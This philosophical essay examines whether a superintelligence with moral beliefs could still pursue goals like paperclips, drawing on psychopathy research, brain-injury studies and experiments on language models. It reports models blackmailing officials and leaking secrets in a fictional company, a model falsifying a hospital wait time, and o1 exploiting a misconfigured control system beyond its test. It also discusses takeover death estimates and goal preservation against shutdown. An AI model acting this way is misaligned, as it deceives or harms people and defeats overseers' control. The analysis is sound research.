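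Lewis's result also allows for particular agents whose desires match their moral beliefs. Schwarz, in *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, imagines a man called Frederick, who wants nothing for its own sake except that the world be as it ought to be. Frederick can desire each thing exactly as much as he believes that it ought to be so, although no such equation holds for all rational credences. An odd consequence is that Frederick must take seriously the possibility that a thing and its opposite both ought to be the case. The proof therefore does not prevent anyone from building a machine that, at least for a time, wants what it believes to be good.

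Stefánsson and Bradley take Desire-as-Belief to be a claim about what rationality requires. People often fail to want what they think good, so a claim about how people actually work could be refuted without mathematics. They quote Smith, whose Humean theory allows that rationality might require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. Piller notes that Lewis saw little difference between motivation and rational motivation, because he thought a state counts as a belief or a desire partly through its rational relations to other states. On Lewis's view, a creature whose states broke the rules of decision theory badly enough might not have beliefs and desires at all.

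A paperclip maximiser can follow those rules. It could be 99% confident that the town's survival would be good, yet hardly desire it, because the survivors would go on using steel. Its desires would still satisfy Jeffrey's formula, and it could learn by conditionalization as well as any agent. If Lewis's proof fails and rationality does require desire to follow belief about goodness, the machine is irrational in that respect, but it can still work out how to get the steel.

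## Knowing what is right without caring, in people and in AI models

The dispute about motivating beliefs relies heavily on imaginary people, such as the charity worker who still thinks she ought to help the sick but has lost all motivation to do so. Psychologists have looked for real people like her among psychopaths and patients with brain injuries, and AI researchers have begun to compare what language models judge to be right with what they do. One clear case of a moral judgement without any motivation would refute unconditional internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them.

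Bad behaviour alone doesn't show that someone knows what is right without caring, because a man who steals while believing that stealing is wrong may still feel some reluctance. But ordinary wrongdoing is a problem for the motivating belief objection, which works only if the moral motive outweighs competing motives.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of empathy and guilt, manipulativeness, and poor impulse control. Psychopaths are more likely than other people to commit crimes, and if they understand as well as anyone that their crimes are wrong, they look a lot like amoralists.

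For *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 men with no record of offending. In 14 of the dilemmas the harm was personal, like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. In the other seven it was impersonal, like flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead of five. All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, and they did not differ significantly on either kind. The psychopaths also scored about the same as the others on a questionnaire about the importance of things like keeping promises and not stealing. In a stress test, however, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths.

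The paper's title claims more than these results show. With groups of 14 and 35, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The psychopaths were more willing than the controls to cause harm in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, though not significantly so. Cima and colleagues also asked participants "Would you X?", which is about what they would do, not whether it would be wrong. They didn't measure how much the psychopaths cared about right and wrong, but inferred a lack of caring from the men's crimes and flat emotional responses.

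Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 French students ten dilemmas in which harming one person would spare several others. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the student can divert the fumes to a room where a single patient is asleep. The students said whether the harmful act was acceptable (judgement) and whether they would do it (choice), and they filled in a questionnaire about psychopathic traits. Each extra ten points on the part of the questionnaire that covers emotional coldness multiplied the odds of saying "I would" by about 1.5 (e^0.40). Scores on that part had no significant effect on whether students called the act acceptable.

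This apparent gap between moral judgement and choice isn't quite the kind that would trouble an internalist. Diverting the fumes may well be right, so a student who would do it is not necessarily ignoring a moral judgement. These were also ordinary students making imaginary choices. Tassy and colleagues suggest that Cima's team found no difference because it asked whether each act was moral. But Cima and colleagues give their question as "Would you X?", and the French study did find an effect with that wording, so the two results conflict.

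*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers (0.14² ≈ 0.02). The correlation was 0.18 in published samples and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. Marshall and colleagues think the simplest explanation may be that psychopaths understand morality but don't care to act on it. However, their measure is only a rough guide to moral understanding, because it counts willingness to sacrifice one person for many as a sign of a deficit, while a utilitarian would often call that the right answer.

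Those who doubt that psychopaths understand morality often rely on a different test. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a small study by the psychologist James Blair in which adult psychopaths tended to miss this difference and said that every transgression would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. An internalist can argue that people who don't see this difference aren't making moral judgements. Cima and colleagues answer that the scenarios in this research were designed for children, and that young psychopaths make the opposite mistake, treating most transgressions as permissible.

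Other research suggests that psychopathy does affect some moral judgements. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and so can miss difficulty in judging acts that distress a victim. The study separated judgements about physical harm from those about emotional distress, and found that psychopathic traits affected judgements about harming others.

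*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that bears on Hare's suggestion that amoralists use "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. The researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's. A psychopath who knows that society condemns an act but personally finds it acceptable disagrees with society about what is wrong, so he isn't an amoralist. His behaviour may fit his own moral judgement.

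### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries may provide a clearer case. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, discusses people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain that helps connect thought with emotion. According to Roskies, these patients have normal moral beliefs but are not inclined to act on them, which makes them "walking counterexamples" to internalism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) adds that they typically score well on tests of moral reasoning, but that their skin shows little of the usual electrical response to moral stimuli and their own reports also suggest that they lack moral motivation.

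The philosopher Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral concepts and reason normally with them, but doubts that they believe their conclusions. Perhaps they reason only hypothetically, and accept only that if slavery is wrong, then so is selling people. Roskies (2006) answers in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that nobody could get from this conditional to "Yes, selling people is wrong" without also accepting that slavery is wrong. The patients give the same answers as everyone else, so they must accept the same premises. If Cholbi says that they only suppose these premises, he has to explain how a brain injury could turn a lifetime of moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

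Roskies thinks that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them. On her view, an injury in adulthood stops moral thought from leading to emotion and action but leaves the beliefs intact. She compares this to damage to the hippocampus, which can stop a person from forming new memories without destroying old ones. If she is right, moral beliefs motivate people because of how human brains are wired.

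The patients are better candidates for amoralists than psychopaths are, because those injured as adults learned what "wrong" means in the normal way. But a weak skin response doesn't prove that someone has no motivation. An internalist can say that the patients form weaker judgements when deciding what to do, and that the attraction of immediate rewards outweighs the weaker motives that result. Cima and colleagues also point out that patients with this damage are more willing than other people to endorse harming someone up close for a greater benefit, so their judgements are not entirely normal.

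The injury also leads patients to make poor decisions in many parts of their lives, not just moral ones. These patients may show that moral knowledge can survive the loss of moral motivation, but they are not examples of an agent that loses that motivation and remains an excellent planner. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would have to be unmoved by its judgements about killing while acting very effectively on its judgements about steel.

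### Professors of ethics

If moral knowledge strongly affected behaviour, one might expect professional ethicists to behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight kinds of behaviour, including voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and eating meat, and could check some of the answers against direct evidence. The ethicists didn't behave clearly better on any of them. For example, 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how many had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

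The survey is compatible with internalism, because an ethicist who eats a steak may feel guilty about it. It fits less well with Danaher's 2012 version of the objection, according to which agents with more accurate moral beliefs are more likely to act well. A defender could reply that ethicists may not have more accurate moral beliefs than other professors. They know more arguments, but they disagree with one another about many moral questions.

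### AI models that act against their own judgement

Researchers can give an AI model the same choice dozens of times, then take away the temptation and try again, which they can't do with a person. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this with 248 short scenarios in *Principled Under Pressure*. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room was 38 minutes, but the state pays a bonus if it is under 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus.

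In one conversation the model reads about Dana and reasons about which option is right before it answers. In another it plays Dana and has to choose immediately, with a single letter. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Reblitz-Richardson focused on scenarios where the temptation had some effect on the model's choices. In 19% of these, OLMo-3 usually took an option that broke the moral norm even though it had judged a different option to be right. Without the temptation, it did so in 10%. Across the 100 scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the temptation raised this rate by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0 to 19. A more precise measure uses the probability the model gives each option before it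 picks one. On this measure, the temptation added 5.4 points, with a margin of error from 2.1 to 8.6.

Some of this gap may arise because the model reasoned before judging but not before acting. Even without a temptation, it favoured the wrong option more when acting than when judging. When Reblitz-Richardson had the models think about the stakes before they acted, their choices moved closer to their judgements. About 30% of the time, rewording a scenario changed which option OLMo-3 judged right, so unstable judgements are another possible explanation. But in the scenarios where it gave the same judgement in all four wordings, temptation had a larger effect on the probability measure, at 7.9 points.

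Thinking mostly made the models follow the stated rule, so its effect gives the objection little support, even though a superintelligence could think a great deal before it acted. In some scenarios, a written rule required approval for an action that would protect an absent person, who would come to harm if the model obeyed the rule. Even then, thinking about the stakes moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying it.

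Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same kind of gap as OLMo-3. The test detected no gap in GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Ai2's Tulu 3. All five are small open models, far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

Larger models have done worse things in tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have all since been replaced by newer models. Models from every developer behaved maliciously in some cases, for example by blackmailing officials or leaking secrets to competitors, although they did well on ordinary tests of moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson notes that some models acknowledged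 in their reasoning that an action was unethical before taking it.

This is the closest a machine has come to the man who steals while believing that stealing is wrong. An internalist can say that the model, like the thief, had a moral motive that its other goals outweighed, but this reply wouldn't help the objector.

When a model's choice doesn't match one of its moral judgements, it may be acting on another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models would hold a patient morally responsible but refuse to give that patient lower priority for care, and overwhelmingly preferred to decide by lottery. Reasoning made this gap wider. The models rated giving such a patient lower priority as more unfair than human participants did (5.6 against 3.9), so the paper concludes that they were applying a competing principle of fairness. One can consistently believe that a smoker is responsible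 for his lung disease and that he should have the same chance of a transplant as anyone else.

Some differences may also be little more than chance. Strakhov and Claude (2025) put the same dilemmas to nine models, first as observers and then as agents, and 47.6% of 351 pairs of choices didn't match. But as Reblitz-Richardson points out, each choice came from a single attempt, with no check on how often a model would change its answer if asked the same question again.

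A determined internalist can deny that any of these models makes moral judgements. Researchers often avoid the issue. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, uses words like "belief" and "value" only to describe measured behaviour and internal representations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes a test that a model should pass before anyone trusts it to act on moral principles. The model has to make an urgent decision, for instance during a chemical spill, where either choice is morally defensible. It loses marks only for being inconsistent or incoherent, or for getting the clear cases wrong. If a model failed, the internalist would have a good reason to say that it had no settled judgement to act against. But, as Dung's argument about the amoralist implies, that wouldn't make the model less dangerous.

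Unconditional internalism is about every mind that makes moral judgements, so a small model that truly made one and had no motive to act on it would refute the view, just as a superintelligence would. The fact that these models are nowhere near superintelligent matters more for claims about what is likely, because a gap between judgement and motive in a small model might disappear in a better one.

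### Whether more capable models have better values

The more capable of today's AI systems tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, according to research cited in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026). Myers and Everett think this is largely because developers work to produce that agreement, for example by training models on people's ratings of their answers. According to them, a highly capable model that hasn't had this training doesn't show the same agreement, and neither does one that someone has trained further to remove its safety training. If so, a model can keep its abilities while its values change.

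Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of two models supports this. Meta and Ai2 each took the same version of Llama 3.1, already trained on a vast amount of text, and trained it further in different ways. Under pressure, Meta's model acted against its own judgement, while Ai2's did not detectably do so. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier work found a similar division inside models, which form a broad understanding of morality while learning from text but learn to refuse bad requests in later training. Refusal uses only a narrow part of that understanding, the part concerned with harm. Moral knowledge and moral behaviour in these models therefore come largely from different stages of training.

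An objector could answer that the later training works partly because the model already understands morality, so greater understanding makes good values easier to instil. Myers and Everett accept that safety training builds on a model's ability to recognise and apply moral norms. But good values would then still depend on someone choosing to instil them, and the same understanding might also help a developer who wanted a model to behave badly.

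Today's leading models learn from similar human writing, and their developers reward similar behaviour, so their values would probably be similar even if intelligence had no effect on values. Their agreement with human intuitions therefore doesn't show that intelligent minds converge on moral truth. A better test would compare models of increasing ability that had learned about the world without any training in how to behave, and check whether the more capable ones made more moral choices.

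### What people expect of intelligent machines

The objection may appeal to people partly because they already expect intelligence and goodness to go together. Myers and Everett tested for this expectation in nine preregistered studies with nearly 3,900 participants. In one study, 362 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Each character began with very low intelligence, and a scientific breakthrough then raised it to a superhuman level. The text defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

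Participants rated either the AI or the man on seven-point scales, before and after the breakthrough. Their ratings of moral competence, such as knowing why people call certain things wrong, rose by about 2.4 points. This is reasonable, because a better planner probably would understand people's morals better. But their ratings of moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm, also rose, by about 0.8 points for the man and about 1.75 for the AI. In another study, 365 people directly estimated how much the breakthrough would change each trait, and on average they also expected it to increase moral motivation.

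A halo effect is when one good quality makes people assume others. Myers and Everett argue that it can't fully explain the results, because the effects weren't uniform. For instance, making an agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence by more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality.

The low starting point may explain some of the increase, because an AI of very low intelligence may be unable to be "concerned with avoiding harm" or with anything else. Some participants may also have been thinking of real products, whose makers try to improve both their abilities and their behaviour. Expecting a more intelligent agent to have better motives is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

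Myers and Everett don't treat their results as evidence for or against the thesis, but the results do give a reason to be wary of the feeling that a superintelligence couldn't possibly care only about paperclips. People may be applying to machines a rule of thumb they learned from other people, who often suffer when they ignore morality. Yet when asked directly how the breakthrough would change OmegaAI, the participants expected it to become more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

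## Whether a strong enough final goal would outweigh the belief

Suppose a paperclip maximiser believes that it is wrong to kill the people of a town, and this belief alone gives it a motive to spare them. It may still want paperclips more. Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate, so long as standing desires "of some sufficient, overriding strength" could move an agent of any intelligence to do anything at all.

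Danaher named this the "overwhelming desire defence" in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, and described the desires as ones that "always cancel out" the motivating power of beliefs. "Outweigh" would be a better word, because an outweighed motive is still there and may affect other choices.

### Trading lives for paperclips

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the machine gives every possible act a score:

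score = *w* × (goal achieved) + *m* × (moral value)

The weights *w* and *m* stand for how strongly the goal and the moral belief motivate the machine. Suppose the goal is to make paperclips, measured in tonnes, and each wrongful death has a moral value of −1, so killing a town of 1,000 people has a moral value of −1,000. If *w* is 100 and *m* is 1, making a tonne of paperclips motivates the machine as much as avoiding 100 wrongful deaths.

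If destroying the town yields 100 tonnes of iron, destroying it scores 100 × 100 − 1,000 = 9,000. Doing nothing scores 0, so the machine destroys the town. If the town would yield only 1 tonne, destroying it scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, and the machine leaves it alone. The two motives balance at 10 tonnes. The blood of a thousand people contains only a few kilograms of iron, so the machine would never kill them for that, though it might kill them to reach an ore deposit under their houses.

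The machine also compares destroying the town with its other options. If it could get 95 tonnes from an uninhabited mountain, that would score 9,500, more than the 9,000 for destroying the town. So the moral motive is strong enough to save the town if the machine has an alternative that is nearly as good, though not if the only alternative is to get nothing.

A larger *w* leaves fewer choices of this kind. If *w* were a billion, the machine would kill the town for a gram of steel, which is roughly one paperclip, but not for a one-in-ten chance of an extra paperclip. Strictly, if the belief always supplies some motive and the motives add up in this way, no superintelligence with the belief could care only about paperclips. But the exception is small enough to fit easily within Bostrom's phrase "more or less", and it would not stop the machine from killing the town for one paperclip.

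### An AI that cares slightly

AI researchers have argued at length about whether a superintelligence that cared only slightly about people would spare humanity. They mostly discuss motives a machine might pick up in training, or from trading with others, rather than moral beliefs. But a weak motive could have similar effects wherever it came from.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates what AIs would give up by sparing people if they had seized all power and were expanding their industry as fast as they could. Keeping people alive would probably delay them by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control, so a very weak motive could be enough. Redwood Research guesses that there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a weak motive and a 20% chance that a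 weak motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and works (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). It might fail because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get round to something so minor. A weak motive also wouldn't do much to stop them from killing people to seize power. Counting all the dangers, Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

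Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that the size of the solar system would not be enough to make a superintelligence leave the Earth alone. If the machine built a shell around the Sun to collect its energy, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. He could spend it on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. In the model, a machine for which *m* is 0 takes the sunlight however little it gains.

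Yudkowsky agrees that a machine would only have to care about people "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But he argues in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that getting it to care slightly is the same problem as getting it to care completely. To run Windows 11 on a computer for even a tiny fraction of the time, you would still have to write all of it.

The motivating belief objection avoids this problem if its first two links hold. Nobody would have to write the motive into the machine, because the machine would acquire it by learning the truth. Most internalists claim only that this motivation would be minimal. That is far too weak to make a superintelligence good, but it might be enough to keep people alive.

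Nate Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have debated whether an AI is likely to care slightly about humans, and what would happen if it did. Christiano argued that humans devote far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures, so it would be odd to be confident that an AI would care a million times less. He still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what people want, and that most of them would turn out badly. For example, a machine might grant everyone's wishes and let all but the most careful people ruin themselves. He also suspected that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Christiano answered that when creatures hate your help, you try something else,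 and that a helper doesn't need a very precise kind of caring to avoid killing them. By the end, Soares took more seriously the possibility that a machine would keep people alive but alter them to suit itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to this worry in "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that giving a machine some humanlike values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. A machine's other preferences may also distort a weak preference, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove its most agonising parasites.

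A true moral belief would avoid some of this trouble, since it would motivate the machine to do what is right, but much depends on which belief it is. Redwood Research points out that a weakly motivated AI might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. A machine that had learned only that killing is wrong might do the same.

A tiny share of a superintelligence's resources can also be an enormous amount. The machine with a *w* of 100 would give up as much as 80 million tonnes of paperclips to avoid killing 8 billion people. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, so a billionth of it is 6 trillion tonnes. If sparing humanity meant giving up 6 trillion tonnes of paperclips, this machine would kill everyone. Redwood Research measures motivation by the share of its resources that an agent would give up, and an agent with the Earth's mass at its disposal that would give up a billionth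 of whatever it had would spare humanity. Whether a weak motive is enough therefore depends on whether the amount the agent would give up grows with its resources.

### Limited goals and absolute priorities

A goal with a limit is easier to outweigh. Suppose the machine only wants to fill a warehouse that holds 1,000 tonnes of paperclips. The goal can then add at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 to the score of any act, so the machine would never kill more than 100,000 people for it. If the wrongness of killing grows without limit as the number of victims rises, the moral motive outweighs any such goal when enough people would die.

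The belief also outweighs the goal in many small conflicts once the warehouse is full. The machine might want the town's steel for a stronger fence, which would raise the chance of keeping its paperclips from 99.9% to 99.99%. That increase is worth 0.0009 × 1,000 = 0.9 tonnes to the machine, far less than the 10 tonnes for which it would kill the town.

The result is the opposite if the goal has no limit but the moral motive does. People often feel little more about a million deaths than about a thousand, and a machine's moral motive might similarly stop growing at a million deaths. The machine would then kill everyone on Earth for anything over 10,000 tonnes.

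Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have unlimited goals. He argues that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with an added mechanism that restricts it. If training gives a machine a hundred different wants, a little more energy will probably help satisfy at least one of them, however much the machine already has. Even a lazy machine might build a hard-working one to serve it. These arguments suggest that unlimited goals are likely, but Bostrom only needs them to be possible.

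An agent could also give one motive absolute priority, which is the clearest example of an overriding desire. If paperclips come first, the machine compares its options by the number of paperclips and uses its moral belief only to break ties. It would kill the whole town for one extra paperclip, but it would spare the town if it expected exactly as many paperclips either way. The belief still motivates it, as unconditional internalism requires, but a machine that makes very precise estimates will hardly ever find a tie.

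If the machine puts morality first, it considers only permissible acts and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. How many it makes depends on how demanding morality is. A morality that always requires the best possible act might leave it no time to make any.

### Authority and strength

Danaher questions whether such overwhelming desires are possible. He expects moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, to motivate very strongly, because a moral belief gives its holder "a decisive reason" to do or not do something. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, he expects a staunch moral realist to say that moral beliefs are themselves likely to be overwhelming, and so would outweigh whatever final goals the agent had. On this view, *m* in the model would always be large enough to outweigh the final goal.

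A decisive reason settles what an agent ought to do, but the motive to do it may not be the agent's strongest motive. A gambler may believe she has decisive reason to go home while she still has the rent money, yet stay at the table until she has lost it.

The eighteenth-century English bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler, in *Upon the Natural Supremacy of Conscience*, compares this to the difference between authority and power in government. An animal that follows bait into a trap acts according to its nature. A man who foresees the same ruin and rushes in anyway is also following his strongest desire, but Butler says he violates his nature, because reasonable concern for his own future has a natural right to govern his appetites, however strong they are. Butler thinks conscience has the same right over all the passions, although it doesn't always have the strength to enforce it, and he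 calls a passion's victory over conscience "mere usurpation".

Butler can therefore hold that conscience is supreme and admit that people often act against it. His argument for its authority also rests on human nature, which he believes God designed for virtue. That argument seems hard to apply to a machine that engineers designed to make paperclips.

A moral realist needs a further premise to get from a moral belief's authority to its motivational strength. Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" includes such a premise, that moral knowledge compels action, but he calls it highly contested.

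One possible premise is that a rational agent's motives are always as strong as it believes its reasons to be. This is an attractive ideal, but a machine can plan well while meeting only part of it. Its motives have to fit its beliefs about how to get paperclips, since it would waste a lot of time if it believed one mine would yield more steel than another but felt more drawn to the poorer mine. Its motive to spare the town could still be much too weak for the reason it believes it has, without making it any worse at mining.

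A realist might instead say that people act against decisive reasons only because they are tired, impulsive or weak-willed, and that a superintelligence would have none of these problems. But the gambler is failing to carry out her own plan, which is why more willpower might get her home with the rent. The machine that destroys the town is already carrying out its plan, so more willpower would only make it more reliable at making paperclips.

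Finally, the realist could make the connection true by definition, so that nobody counts as believing she has a decisive reason unless the resulting motive outweighs her others. But then the gambler would have been wrong all evening about what she believed, which is hard to accept. The definition would also just move the difficulty back to the first link, as with moral judgement.

### Strong desires in trained machines

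Critics also object that engineers train modern AI systems and see what motives emerge, rather than giving them fixed desires. If engineers did learn how to give a machine an overriding goal, they could presumably give it a good one.

But a desire such as hunger can be strong without anyone having chosen it. Dung points out that most of the best AI systems are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores what the system does and the system learns to get high scores. Engineers can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward, including the score in a video game. When they specify the reward badly, the system may become very good at something meaningless, such as moving in circles forever to collect points. Dung takes this as some reason to think that the goals of such systems are independent of their abilities. He leaves open whether engineers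 could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence no matter which reward they chose, and whether the argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

Yudkowsky describes a case in which training seems to have made a model very persistent. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a hacking exercise that required breaking into a program to retrieve a piece of text. The program hadn't started because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding successful reasoning on difficult questions, and Yudkowsky argues that this kind of persistence comes with learning to solve hard problems. The case suggests that trained systems can pursue goals with determination, though persistence at one task isn't the same as wanting one thing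 above everything else.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on who builds the machine. Careful engineers who could choose its goal would choose a good one, but careless or malicious engineers might not.

Another objection is that people can overcome strong instincts by thinking about them. Many people, for example, have stopped condemning harmless practices that still disgust them. If people can do this, perhaps a superintelligence could overcome its desire for paperclips.

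Dung suggests comparing a machine's final goal to basic human drives like those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers complicate the comparison, since some of them starve to death for a moral belief. But they do so while still feeling hungry, and many people with equally firm beliefs couldn't. Breathing is a better example for Dung. Someone who holds her breath for a good cause will eventually pass out and start breathing again, however good the cause is. An objector may say that breathing is a reflex rather than a desire, but a machine's goal might work in much the same way. (Whether reflection could remove the goal altogether, instead of merely outweighing it, is a separate question.)

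### One possible machine

Bostrom needs only one possible superintelligence with an overriding desire. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes a weak version of the thesis, on which he could also choose the machine's environment. If every town stood on a thousand tonnes of ore and there was no iron anywhere else, even the machine with a *w* of 100 would destroy every town.

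The model can't prove that such a machine is possible, because it treats *w* and *m* as numbers one can set freely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects more generally that classical decision theory simply assumes that an agent's knowledge and values are independent. Danaher also reasonably complains that Bostrom merely claims that overwhelming desires are possible.

Still, people often want something much more than they want to do right. Many parents would let several strangers die to save their own child, even while believing that it was wrong. If a mind can want one thing a hundred times as much as it wants to do right, it is hard to see why another mind couldn't want it a million times as much. An objector would have to argue that, in every possible mind, the moral motive always grows stronger than anything else the mind wants.

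One reader of Danaher has argued that Bostrom's reply is hardly different from the Humean theory. We can measure a motive's strength only by comparing it with other motives. So if an agent's desires can overwhelm any motivating belief, its beliefs motivate it only weakly, and the Humean theory is close enough to the truth for Bostrom's purposes.

This is nearly right about a machine that gives paperclips absolute priority, since its moral belief makes a difference only when options are tied on paperclips. But the Humean theory is about every mind, while Bostrom's reply requires only one possible mind in which the final goal outweighs the moral belief. Someone who thinks that moral beliefs are the strongest motives humans have can accept his reply and still reject the Humean theory.

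The two views also predict different behaviour when the moral motive is weak but not negligible. If the Humean theory is true, a machine that wants only paperclips has an *m* of 0 and will take the Earth's sunlight for any gain, however small. A machine with a small positive *m* might kill everyone for a galaxy's worth of steel but leave the sunlight alone if the sunlight was worth little enough to it.

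## Whether a final goal would survive reflection and new beliefs

Even if a paperclip maximiser's moral motive is strong enough to make it save the town, it may still want paperclips. The motivating belief objection succeeds only if the machine would lose that goal, or if no mind with the moral belief could have had the goal. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that intelligent agents have good reason to keep their final goals, whatever these are.

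### Judging a new goal by the old one

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who could alter it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would destroy what the present agent wants to preserve, so the present agent will try very hard to prevent the change.

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them. Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity". The reasoning doesn't apply to instrumental goals. For software, Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is even more fundamental than survival. A machine that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one body if a copy will pursue the same goal.

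If *U* is the agent's present measure of success, such as the number of paperclips, it will change its goal only if

expected *U* after the change > expected *U* without it.

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, when considering whether to make thumbtacks instead, will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. It will therefore usually keep its current goal, because the comparison leaves out any merits of making thumbtacks that don't affect the number of paperclips.

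There is still dispute over how general this tendency is. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow finds that randomly selected desires bias agents towards certain choices, including preserving their desires, but don't guarantee those choices. This matters more for predictions about superintelligence than for the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that one possible agent would keep its goal.

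### An agent with two motives

Once the moral belief motivates the machine, it no longer judges a change by the paperclip goal alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each one has.

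In the simple model from earlier, a machine scores each act as *w* × (tonnes of paperclips) + *m* × (moral value). If it scores changes to itself in the same way, it will try to preserve the whole formula. Even if moral value outweighs paperclips whenever the two conflict, the machine has no reason to remove its desire for paperclips, since making them from an unclaimed asteroid still raises the score. For the same reason, it will keep a moral motive it already has, even a faint one.

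The machine might remove the goal if it believed that merely having it was wrong. Suppose *w* is 100 and *m* is 1, and the machine expects to make 50 tonnes of paperclips harmlessly if it keeps the goal. Those paperclips are worth 5,000. If the machine thinks that having such a goal is as bad as 10,000 wrongful deaths, keeping it scores −5,000 and deleting it scores 0, so the machine deletes it. But it is hard to see why wanting paperclips would be that bad in a machine that never hurts anyone to get them.

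### When an agent would choose to change

Bostrom lists four reasons an agent might deliberately change its final goals. An agent that wants others to trust it may make keeping its promises a final goal and let them check that it has done so. If others care what its goals are, it may have a reason to change those goals to please or frustrate them. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, storing part of a complicated goal may take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth.

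The goal of becoming compassionate seems the most useful to an objector, because an agent might acquire this goal by coming to believe that it ought to care about people. But that belief would first have to motivate the agent, and the new motive would have to outweigh the agent's desire to keep its existing goals.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* develops the cases that involve other agents. A paperclip maximiser that is still weak might promise to look after its programmers if they don't turn it off. They would have no reason to believe it, since it could break the promise once it was powerful. So it might actually change its goal, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and make its code easier to read so that they could see the change. It would expect to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

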